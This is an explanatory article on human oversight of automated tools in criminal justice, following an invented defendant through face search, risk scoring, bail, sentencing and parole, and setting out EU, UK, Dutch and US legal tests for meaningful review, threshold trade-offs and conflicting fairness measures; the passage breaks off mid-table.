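# Human oversight of automated decisions in criminal justice: what meaningful control requires at each stage

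## Automated tools in criminal justice and the case for human control

Human oversight of automated decisions in criminal justice is the control people exercise over software that police, prosecutors, courts, prisons and probation services use when deciding how to treat someone. Some of this software searches for matching faces, some estimates how likely a person is to commit another offence or miss a court date, and a newer kind drafts reports. The rules usually leave the decision to a person, such as a detective, a judge or a parole board. It is less clear how often that person changes the outcome, and whether the accused gets anything they can contest.

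Human oversight covers a tool's whole life, from its design to its withdrawal. Human review is one part of oversight, in which a person examines the tool's output in a single case before anyone acts on it. People who argue about human control often mean only review, and several of the disagreements below look different once we distinguish review from oversight.

### One suspect, from the street to parole

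Suppose a shop camera films a burglary and the police suspect a 23-year-old called Sam Carter. In this invented case, his route through the criminal justice system combines tools from the United States and from England and Wales.

A detective runs a still from a video through facial recognition software, which compares the face with stored photographs and returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces. The detective then decides whether any face on the list is worth pursuing. Under many police policies, a match is only an investigative lead, which justifies further enquiries but not, on its own, an arrest.

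After the enquiries lead to Carter's arrest, a language model may turn the officer's notes or recordings into a first draft of the case report. The officer corrects and signs the draft, and a prosecutor later reads it. This use is recent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024) described officials as only beginning to deploy generative systems.

Other software directly affects charging decisions. Durham Constabulary, a police force in northern England, used a program called the Harm Assessment Risk Tool to sort arrested people by their risk of reoffending. The force offered people in the medium band a four-month programme and did not charge those who completed it. This example comes from *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (2022), a survey of tools in England and Wales, which also found that the Crown Prosecution Service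 was deciding charges without algorithmic help. Some American prosecutors have gone further. Prosecutors in Chicago and New York have used predictive models to concentrate on high-risk individuals, according to the Brookings Institution guide *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice*. In San Francisco, the district attorney's software hides information about race in the case file before the charging decision.

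At the bail hearing, the court uses a risk assessment tool on Carter for the first time. Such a tool turns facts about a person into a score for the risk of a future event. Many American courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which takes nine facts, mostly about age and past misconduct, and produces separate scores for the risk of any new crime, a new violent crime, and failure to appear in court. A separate table converts the scores into recommended release conditions. The judge makes the decision and may disregard the recommendation.

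If Carter pleads guilty in England, the court can ask the probation service for a pre-sentence report, which an officer writes after interviewing him. The report includes a reconviction score, which uses his age, gender and criminal record to estimate how likely he is to reoffend within one and two years. It also includes a score for serious reoffending and a screening for serious harm, graded from low to very high. A judge or magistrate then passes sentence. The best-known American tool of this kind is COMPAS, which is sold commercially. In *Loomis*, a 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a COMPAS score so long as it did not determine the sentence.

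In an English prison, staff enter Carter's details into a digital categorisation service, which highlights risk information and suggests a security category. Staff review the suggestion and can change it. When the parole board decides whether to release him, it may have another forecast to consider. The assessment system in English and Welsh prisons combines fixed facts, such as past convictions, with changeable ones, such as work, relationships and drug use.

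### What is inside a risk score

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in courts and parole boards, found that most deployed tools use old statistical methods rather than machine learning. These tools are simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests. They are weighted checklists that add points for some facts, subtract points for others and report the total.

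The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way of estimating how far each fact shifts the odds of a yes-or-no outcome. The developers rounded the results to whole numbers to make them easy for staff to add up. The company that sells COMPAS publishes little about how it works, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it arrived at something close to a weighted sum. For the LSI-R, another widely used instrument, researchers chose the form of the calculation based on theory and earlier studies rather than learning it from data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployment of advanced machine learning for this purpose, a system at the Pennsylvania parole board that pools the results of many decision trees.

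This makes sense because machine learning helps most with images, sound and text, where the data contain complicated patterns. A risk tool usually has only a handful of inputs, such as age, criminal history, pending charges and employment, and studies disagree about whether newer methods predict crime any better from them. Very simple tools can do well. The Brookings Institution describes a simulation by Jung and colleagues of a checklist with two items, the defendant's age and the number of past failures to appear. In the jurisdiction they studied, individual judges released between about 50 and almost 90 per cent of defendants. Had the judges followed the checklist, they would have detained 30 per cent fewer people with no corresponding rise in pretrial misconduct. The simulation does not show how judges would use the checklist in practice.

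The simplicity matters for oversight because a defence lawyer can recompute a nine-item checklist. When a lawyer cannot recompute a score, the reason may be commercial secrecy rather than complexity. Eric Loomis, the defendant in the Wisconsin case, could not find out how COMPAS had weighted the facts about him because the company withheld the details. But even with full access to the software, a lawyer could not retrace the results of face search or machine drafting by hand.

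### Thresholds, errors and the words for review

A tool produces a score, but officials mostly act on a label, such as "high risk" or "possible match," which the tool assigns when the score exceeds a threshold. Any threshold will misclassify some people, either by wrongly flagging them (false positives) or by wrongly failing to flag them (false negatives).

An invented example shows how the two trade off. Take 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 would be rearrested if released.

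| Threshold | Labelled high risk | False positives | False negatives | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 260 | 60 | 680 |
| High | 150 | 75 | 125 | 800 |
| Nobody flagged | 0 | 0 | 200 | 800 |

Moving from the low threshold to the high one spares 185 people a wrong label but misses 65 more who are later rearrested. Statistics can't settle whether that trade-off is worthwhile. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative, and a judge who sees only the words "high risk" never gets to make it. The last row shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure, since a tool that flagged nobody would label as many people correctly as the high threshold does and still be useless.

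If the judge releases Carter although the tool labelled him high risk, that is an override, a decision by the human reviewer that departs from the tool's output. Detaining someone the tool labelled low risk is also an override. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes both kinds of override less likely.

When nobody overrides a tool, the tool may have been right or nobody may have checked. Formal review satisfies a rule on paper, whether or not it could change the result. Meaningful oversight needs people who have the information, time, training and authority to change the result, and who record their reasons and answer for them. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) discusses a plan for unemployment benefits in Nevada that shows how a procedure can slide towards formal review. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from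 three hours to five minutes. Software drafts the recommendation, and a human referee who agrees simply signs it. A referee who disagrees must revise the document, and the department then investigates the discrepancy, so disagreeing takes more work than agreeing.

Contestability is Carter's practical ability to learn that officials used a tool, examine it, dispute its output and obtain a remedy. Officials can review the output carefully and still leave him without this ability. If nobody tells him that a face search led to him, for example, he cannot dispute the result. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right of this kind, modelled on due process, in addition to rules that govern systems in advance.

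### The argument for control, and what critics say

The case for human control at every stage has four premises:

1. Tools make mistakes.
2. Some facts that matter never reach them.
3. A decision about liberty needs someone who can give reasons for it and be held responsible.
4. A check at the last step cannot repair choices made earlier.

If all four hold, people have to control a tool during its development, validation and use. Validation means testing how well the tool performs on the people and in the setting where officials will use it.

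Automated tools make mistakes. In one systematic review of six pretrial instruments, the standard measure of ranking ability ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A value of 0.7 means that, given a randomly chosen person who will go on to offend and another who will not, the tool gives the first person a higher score about seven times in ten.

People make mistakes too. Huq (2020) starts from this point in *A Right to a Human Decision*, a thorough critique of the idea that anyone facing a machine's decision is entitled to a human one. He argues that when a person and a machine can perform the same predictive task, the machine will often make fewer errors overall, and human review may add errors. He cites several studies in which officials' overrides made predictions worse. He also cites the federal sentencing guidelines, which are in effect a simple algorithm on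 paper. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, sentencing differences between judges grew sharply, almost doubling in some places.

Newer evidence suggests that magistrates often decide similar cases differently. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. They fitted small decision trees to each magistrate's rulings, after setting aside cases that no simple model could predict. For 17 of the 21, a tree reproduced at least 85 per cent of the remaining decisions, but the trees differed between magistrates. In matched cases, the same magistrate reached the same result 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates did so only about 55 per cent of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases, so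 the outcome for a defendant like Carter, who is 23, could depend on which of them was sitting. Some of the variation may reflect facts that the court data did not capture, and the study does not establish which magistrates were right. Still, it weakens the case for relying on an unaided judge to correct a tool's errors.

The objection weakens the case for relying on human review to lower the average error rate, but it does much less to weaken the case for human oversight. Huq himself proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", one free of flawed training data and subject to standards of performance, privacy and equality. Somebody has to set those standards, test the tools and withdraw the ones that fail, and this work is a form of human control exercised before and alongside individual cases.

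The premise about missing facts makes a stronger argument for looking at each person. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, *X* is the recorded facts, *U* is the relevant facts available to the judge but not to the tool, and *ε* is noise that sways the judge, such as fatigue or a defendant's manner. The tool's prediction is *f*(*X*), and the judge's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*). Human review improves a prediction when *U* improves the judge's accuracy more than *ε* worsens it.

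The Harris County study provides rare evidence about *U*. About 18 per cent of all decisions fitted none of the good simple models of the magistrate who made them. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 such cases and traced every one to an error on a form, events in another county or a detail from the hearing that the database lacked. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and the magistrate released him. A checklist that counts missed court dates would have counted his absence without taking the explanation into account.

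Huq also answers this point, using the example of Catherine Taylor. An automated background check wrongly flagged Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she was denied federal housing assistance until a conscientious official looked into it. Such cases are moving, but Huq thinks they mislead, because a right of appeal to a human will attract people with bad claims as well as good ones, and the wealthy and well informed may use it most. If a tool lacks an important fact, he thinks it is better to add it to the data, which helps everyone, not only those who complain.

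*Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* (Binns, 2022) defends individual justice, the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones, and argues that only human judgment can serve it. *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) gives the reasoning in more detail. A model treats a person as a set of features, and any two people who share those features get the same result. Adding features makes these groups smaller, but no list of features is long enough to eliminate them. A human reviewer can consider information that nobody thought to record, and can weigh mitigating circumstances in a way the model cannot.

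This argument defeats the suggestion that better data could make review unnecessary in principle, since a circumstance that arises once in ten thousand cases will hardly ever be included on a checklist. It does not refute Huq's arithmetic, because a reviewer who catches the rare exception may also make errors in many ordinary cases. It is also fair to reply that human judges generalise too. The Brookings Institution notes that any prediction about one defendant, whoever makes it, draws on how similar people behaved before. Binns concedes that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, and that it can itself become unequal if only some people get a human's attention. The argument therefore supports review by someone who has access to facts outside the tool and looks for them, but not review by someone who sees only the same file and the same score.

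A person should have to give the reasons for detention partly because officials impose it on someone, who is owed an account from somebody who can be questioned and overruled. Huq doubts that this requires a human decision in each case. States often act without giving reasons, as when the Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and human minds are opaque as well. A tool does have reasons behind it, which its designers supplied when they chose the data and the outcome to predict. A summary hearing before a hostile official may also injure someone's dignity more than an impersonal score would. The legal scholar Adam-Prassl (2026) argues in *The Right to a Human Decision* that this right in European data protection law has failed on every ground people offer for it, from accuracy to dignity, and that the law needs wider mechanisms to support human agency.

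These are good objections to requiring a signature on a form, but weaker objections to requiring that someone be responsible for the decision. A designer's reasons explain why missed court dates count in general, but not why Carter's should count when he was in a cell in another county. Huq also accepts that machines should not make decisions with a moral component. Bail has one, because someone must decide how many people to detain wrongly for each offence prevented, as the table above shows. A legislature or a court could make that choice openly and defend it, but the person who answers for it will often not be the person conducting the review.

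By the time Carter's judge sees a score, other people have chosen what the tool predicts, which records it uses and where the threshold lies. The judge can reject the result but cannot redo those choices. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a common mistake in which policymakers notice something a machine does badly and add a human to make up for it. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what men and machines "are better at". Solove and Matsumi (2024), who are themselves sceptical of automated decisions about people, add that humans often perform badly when they review algorithmic output.

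Earlier results also affect later ones. If a poor face match leads to Carter's arrest, the arrest can become a pending charge in a later risk score. A conviction enters the criminal history that the sentencing report and the parole forecast use. Each reviewer may check the current tool carefully and still accept a mistaken entry from an earlier stage.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges override them often. Design flaws may therefore matter less in those decisions, but a tool that judges ignore also does not protect anyone from the judges' own inconsistency. The finding does not carry over to face search, where the software's list can determine whom the police look at in the first place.

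The remaining objection is that individual review uses money and staff time that could go to testing the tool. Huq would generally favor testing, because a correction to the tool reaches every later case. He is probably right about defects that affect many people in the same way, such as a bad threshold or a skewed set of records. But a defendant who has an innocent explanation for a missed court date needs a hearing before someone who can listen to the explanation and act on it.

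## What the law requires of a human reviewer

The oldest legal test for human review comes from European data protection law. A 1995 directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Article 22 of its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), keeps the rule for decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, based on explicit consent, or authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

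When police and prosecutors in the EU investigate or prosecute crime, their handling of personal data is governed by the Law Enforcement Directive, not the GDPR. Each EU country writes the directive into its own law. Article 11 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law can authorise such decisions, but it has to give the person at least a right to human intervention. There is no exception for consent, which makes sense because a suspect is rarely free to refuse.

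### How a token check escapes the rule

Both articles leave a gap. If an officer glances at a score and clicks "confirm", the decision is arguably no longer based solely on automated processing, so neither the ban nor the safeguards attached to its exceptions would apply.

European regulators have tried to close the gap with joint guidelines, in which they require human involvement to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture" and warn organisations not to fabricate it. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, builds on those guidelines but acknowledges that nobody has yet fully defined "meaningful".

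The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a different approach to the problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from the agency. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad description of its methods. It withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

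Article 22 applies to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU held that when a score plays such a "determining role", calculating it is itself an automated decision, even if someone else takes the final step. Otherwise the agency that calculated the score would not have to explain it, because the agency would not have made a decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally did not know how the score worked.

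After *SCHUFA*, the legal analysis depends on how much the score contributed to the outcome, and showing that a person was involved before the outcome was decided is not enough. The Wisconsin Supreme Court made a similar distinction in *Loomis*.

The judgment sets no rate of agreement at which a score counts as determining the decision, and a high rate does not by itself prove that it did. SCHUFA also interprets the GDPR rather than the Law Enforcement Directive. The two articles are worded similarly enough that the reasoning probably carries over to a police risk score, but the judgment does not decide the point.

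In advice to the government, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024) concluded that agencies don't need specific legislation to use software that picks people out for a closer look, if a meaningful human assessment follows. The agencies must first investigate and deal with the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically.

### What the reviewer of a "hit" has to do

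SCHUFA helps to identify decisions that a human did not really make, but it offers little guidance on what a proper review involves. An earlier CJEU case, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), offers more. Under an EU directive, airlines send booking data to a national passenger information unit. The unit's software compares the data with police databases and with preset criteria meant to pick out people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. A member of staff must review each hit individually, by non-automated means, before the unit can pass it to the police.

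The court accepted this system on strict conditions. It noted that the automated stage has a fairly substantial margin of error, so the review must be able to catch false positives and discriminatory results. The unit needs enough staff and resources. Each country must give reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, partly so that different reviewers treat similar hits alike.

The court also ruled that the unit must not pass a hit on if the review finds nothing that could support a reasonable suspicion. A reviewer who does nothing therefore protects the passenger, because the hit is not passed on unless a person finds grounds for it. In most of the systems that Sam Carter meets, by contrast, the output stands unless somebody objects.

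The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria or weights without human intervention or review. It reasoned that it might be impossible to understand why such a program reported a hit, which would make the individual review redundant and could leave the passenger unable to challenge the result in court. Read literally, this does not cover a model that is trained once and then frozen, but the concern about opacity still applies, particularly to face recognition. The ruling interprets one directive about air travel, so it does not bind a detective running a face search, but it is the court's fullest account of individual review.

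### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates the tools themselves. It places duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The heaviest duties apply to the "high-risk" uses listed in Annex III. The rough classification below is based on that list and on examples the European Commission has published to help classify law enforcement tools.

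| Use | Treatment under the Act |
|---|---|
| Searching stored photographs for an unknown face | High-risk |
| Confirming that someone is who they claim to be | Not high-risk |
| Assessing the reliability of evidence | High-risk |
| Scoring a detained or convicted person's risk of reoffending | High-risk |
| Predicting a person's offending from profiling alone | Banned |
| Forecasting where burglaries will happen, without naming anyone | Outside the law enforcement list |
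| Sorting past convictions into a case file for an officer | Exempt as a preparatory task |
| Helping a judge research the facts and apply the law | High-risk |

The risk score is high-risk whether police, probation officers, prisons or courts use it. The law enforcement entries do not mention software that drafts an officer's report. Sorting convictions is exempt, but a file that leaves out an acquittal will mislead the reviewer just as a bad score would. In May 2026, the Commission was still consulting on the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

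The Act may also not cover the simplest tools. It covers software that infers from its inputs how to produce an output, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Lawyers could argue either way about a weighted checklist such as the Public Safety Assessment, whose developers appear to have derived the weights from data.

The ban on predicting crime covers AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to assess the risk that someone will commit an offence. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

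In its examples, the Commission treats detention as enough to meet that condition. One example is a tool that scores young suspects after the police have detained them, which the Commission classes as high-risk rather than banned. On this reading, the police might lawfully use a tool on Carter the day after his arrest that they could not have used the day before, even if a poor face match led to the arrest. The human assessment before the arrest therefore matters a great deal, but the ban does nothing to guarantee its quality.

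#### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 sets the Act's standard for human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limits, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

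This is a good list, but it describes only what the reviewer must be able to do, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require the reviewer to do any of these things in a particular case, spend a minimum amount of time on the review, or record reasons. A reviewer can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it.

Inspectors will find the standard hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but must watch staff work to find out whether they know when to press it.

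Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A police force therefore cannot meet its duties simply by buying a well-designed product.

#### Two people for a face match

The Act goes further for remote biometric identification, which includes searching for a face in a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

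The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who relies on the first will catch fewer mistakes. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10 of every 100 false matches. If their mistakes are independent, only about one false match in 100 gets past both. If the second reviewer just trusts the first, all 10 get through. Real reviewers probably fall in between, because a lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool another.

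Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from the two-person rule only if EU or national law provides that the rule would be disproportionate. Lawmakers can therefore waive the Act's strictest review rule in settings where a mistaken identification can lead to arrest or detention.

#### When the duties begin

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The Act will cover systems already in service by then only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A police force that starts using a risk tool in November 2027 could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

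The same regulation softened a general duty to train staff but did not change Article 26. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", and now have to take measures to support its development.

The delay came partly because the technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covered quality management. For now, someone in Carter's position in the EU has to rely mainly on the older data protection rules and the ban.

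### British, Dutch and American tests

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote its rule on automated decisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The same test applies to police forces under the separate rules for law enforcement data.

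This puts the idea of a token check into the statute, but the Act reduced the consequences of failing the test. Tight limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as biometric identifiers. For other data, a force can generally take a significant automated decision if it tells the person and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can sometimes withhold these safeguards, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a human later reconsiders the decision. Ministers can specify by regulation what does or does not count as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

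The Dutch guide is not binding, but it is more practical, giving organisations questions to ask about the people, technology, process and governance behind a review. The consultation draft emphasises whether reviewers can consider all relevant factors, including facts the software never had. A person can see that a suspiciously large sum is a misplaced comma, or that an address is blank because the authorities are protecting it. The authority warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers have no room to make such judgments. The draft also acknowledges that people have their own biases, and that contacting someone for more information can significantly affect them. The authority published the final version in July 2025. Digital Government's notice *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) repeats that the intervention should not be merely symbolic.

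The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The main federal policy is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under this policy, an AI system is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone's rights. Federal agencies that use such systems must train their operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. Senior agency officials can waive these requirements in some cases.

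"Principal basis" is close to the CJEU's "determining role", and an agency can likewise argue that the standard isn't met because the score was only one factor among several. The memorandum gives little guidance on how to distinguish suitable oversight from merely signing off on a decision. It also does not cover the state courts and local police forces that handle most American criminal cases.

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) gives the clearest definition of meaningful human oversight. It lists six elements: access to information, sufficient time, training, authority to override, documentation and accountability. The framework is voluntary, and the American task force that produced it, which includes police executives, civil rights advocates and formerly incarcerated people, has no power to enforce it.

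The framework would prohibit tools that make decisions about liberty without the possibility of substantial human review. Under it, agencies should also publish how often staff override a system and why. The override rate would help show how much a score contributes to decisions in practice, which SCHUFA leaves open.

### Three reviewers

Three hypothetical reviewers show where these rules differ. A police analyst confirms 200 risk labels an hour. A parole official sees only a score. A probation officer may override a score but must justify each override to a superior. The table shows how the rules would likely apply to each.

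| Rule | Analyst, 200 an hour | Official, score only | Officer, must justify overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law after SCHUFA | Probably not enough | Not enough | Depends on practice |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Could pass | Could pass | Could pass |
| UK "meaningful involvement" | Probably not enough | Not enough | Probably enough |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Fails on time | Fails on information | Passes on paper |

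The analyst has 18 seconds for each case. If the software explains its labels well, the override button works, and the analyst is trained and free to use it, the provider has done most of what Article 14 requires. A lawyer could argue that "necessary support" in Article 26 includes time, or that effective oversight is impossible at that speed, but the Act does not mention time. The Council on Criminal Justice does mention it, and the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens includes workload in its guide.

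Someone challenging the decision under data protection law would argue that the analyst's signature is a token gesture and the label is the real decision. The force could reply that the analyst rarely objects because the tool is rarely wrong. The time spent on each case is better evidence than the agreement rate, because nobody can read a case file in 18 seconds, however accurate the tool is. But none of these rules sets a minimum time, and a single figure would not suit every task. A few seconds may be enough to reject an obviously wrong face match, but not to confirm a match.

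The parole official fails most of the tests more clearly, because the official has only the score to base a decision on. The AI Act is again the exception, because a provider could explain exactly what "8 out of 10" means and how often such scores are wrong, and the official would then understand the tool while knowing nothing about the prisoner. Giving the official the prisoner's file would help, but less so if it holds only the facts that produced the score. The official also needs to be able to hear Carter's explanation for a missed court date.

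The probation officer is the hardest case. An officer who overrides the score has to give reasons, while one who agrees with it has nothing to explain. As with the benefit referees in Nevada, disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, and for the probation officer it also invites scrutiny from someone who may influence the officer's career. If overrides become rare as a result, the score may be playing a determining role even though the officer formally has full authority. Requiring reasons is not a defect in itself, and the Council wants agencies to document every override and the reason for it.

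A superior who can veto an override makes the final decision in those cases, and so needs the same information and time as the officer. A superior who reads only the overrides will catch some bad ones but will never see the cases where the officer wrongly accepted the score. Suppose the officer handles 1,000 scores, of which 100 are wrong, and overrides 40, 30 of them correctly. The superior reviews those 40 files and may find the 10 mistaken overrides, but the other 70 wrong scores are among the 960 files that nobody reads again. Requiring a short reason for every decision, and checking a sample of both overrides and accepted scores, would remove most of the penalty for disagreeing and give the superior a chance of finding those errors. None of the rules above clearly requires this.

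## Development: choices made before any case is reviewed

The developers of a risk assessment tool make at least six choices that a later reviewer has to accept: the outcome to predict, the records to learn from, the factors to count, the threshold, the measure of fairness, and the words or colours used to show staff the result.

### Predicting arrests instead of crimes

Courts and police want to know whether someone will commit a crime, but nobody has a full record of who commits crimes, so developers usually train their tools on arrests. Yeung and Harkens (2023), in *How do ‘technical’ design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, explain that arrests are a poor substitute because police arrest some people who are never charged, courts acquit some of those who are, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. The designers of Durham's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART)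 built it from five years of custody records and described it as forecasting whether a person would commit an offence within two years, though Yeung and Harkens would call it an arrest predictor.

Whether a tool predicts rearrest or offending can affect whether a decision is lawful. English public law requires officials to decide on the grounds that a statute makes relevant, and one ground for refusing bail is that detention is necessary to prevent an offence. Yeung and Harkens conclude that a court could not lawfully detain someone solely because a tool predicted rearrest. The forecast may still be useful as one piece of evidence, provided the court knows that it predicts rearrest, not offending.

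Designers also have to choose how serious an offence must be to count. Bail and parole decisions are supposed to depend mainly on the risk of violence, but the COMPAS recidivism score predicts any new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, point out that arrests for violence are fairly rare, so designers must choose between a few meaningful records and many less meaningful ones. If they use the larger set, someone unlikely to hurt anybody but likely to be caught with drugs can get a high score. Drug arrests also depend heavily on whom the police search. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures in which Black Americans account for 29 per cent of drug arrests but only 12.5 per cent of illegal drug users.

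### Choosing the records and the factors

After the riots of 2011, London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix, a list of people it thought might be involved in gang violence, with a harm score for each. Each entry needed intelligence from more than one source, but Yeung and Harkens report that this intelligence could include being related to someone on the list or sharing social media posts that mentioned a gang. The list also included victims, with a score of zero. In 2018 the UK's data protection regulator ruled that the list broke the law, partly because it did not separate victims from suspected gang members. Police stopped and searched listed people more often than the general population, so an officer who checked only whether a score was correct would have missed the effect of simply being on the list.

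An agency that holds records lawfully may still not be allowed to combine them. In 2020 a Dutch court accepted that the state could use software to look for welfare fraud but struck down a tool called SyRI. The court found the intrusion on privacy disproportionate because the tool joined so many unrelated government records into personal profiles.

Developers then decide which facts in the records should count. They usually leave out race, but this does not remove race from the results. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that tools typically use age, and that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out gender can also be unfair, since a tool that treats women like men may overestimate women's risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that risk tools leave gender out, although the English reconviction score that Sam Carter receives includes it.

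A factor can make a tool better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote an example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel in which two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer offences but is still more likely to be rearrested. A developer who judged the neighbourhood factor only by how well it predicted rearrest would keep it.

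### Where to put the threshold

Take another 1,000 invented defendants, of whom 200 would be rearrested if released. A developer is choosing between two thresholds on the same score.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 300 | 150 |
| Flagged correctly | 120 | 75 |
| False positives | 300 − 120 = 180 | 150 − 75 = 75 |
| False negatives | 200 − 120 = 80 | 200 − 75 = 125 |
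| Share of flags that are right | 120 ÷ 300 = 40% | 75 ÷ 150 = 50% |

Everyone above threshold B is also above threshold A, so the choice affects only the 150 people who score between the two. Of these, 45 would be rearrested and 105 would not. If a flag leads to detention, someone has to decide whether preventing 45 people from being rearrested justifies detaining 105 others needlessly. Threshold A is better if a missed rearrest is more than about 2.3 times (105 ÷ 45) as bad as a needless detention, and otherwise B is better. A statistician can calculate that ratio, but judging how bad a missed rearrest is compared with a needless detention means weighing liberty against safety.

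Views on how to weigh these two errors differ widely. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive, which would favour A. Yeung and Harkens argue that for people awaiting trial, whom the law presumes innocent, a needless detention is far worse than a missed rearrest. They do not apply this view to a threshold like B, where half of the people flagged would not be rearrested. If a needless detention is even slightly worse than a missed rearrest, a court would do better to release all 1,000 defendants than to detain everyone above B. The tool would be worth using for detention only at a higher threshold where most of the flags were right, or for outcomes much more serious than an ordinary rearrest.

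HART's designers, by contrast, deliberately made false positives more likely in the high-risk band. Sheena Urwin, then the force's head of criminal justice, explained in a master's thesis that "it is worse to misclassify a dangerous offender as harmless" than to make the reverse mistake. Yeung and Harkens object that this ignores the presumption of innocence. The presumption does not settle the exact ratio between the two kinds of error, since English law already allows courts to detain some unconvicted people to prevent offences. HART only helped to pick out moderate-risk people for the programme that Durham offered instead of prosecution, and did not decide who was detained. That makes the designers' choice harder to defend, because wrongly labelling a moderate-risk person as high risk excluded someone whom the programme was meant to help.

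### Two measures of fairness that conflict

The developer may also want to treat two groups of defendants equally. One measure is equal predictive value, which means that a flag is right equally often in both groups. Another is equal error rates, which means that people who would not be rearrested are equally likely to be flagged in both groups, and people who would be rearrested are equally likely not to be flagged.

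In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS failed the second test in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The company replied that COMPAS passed the first test. Both claims were true. Chouldechova proved that the two tests had to conflict because the groups had different base rates, meaning the share of each group who reoffend. In these data, the rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants.

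To see why, divide the 1,000 invented defendants at threshold A into two groups of 500.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be rearrested | 150 | 50 |
| Flagged | 225 | 75 |
| Flagged correctly | 90 | 30 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 60 of 150 = 40% | 20 of 50 = 40% |
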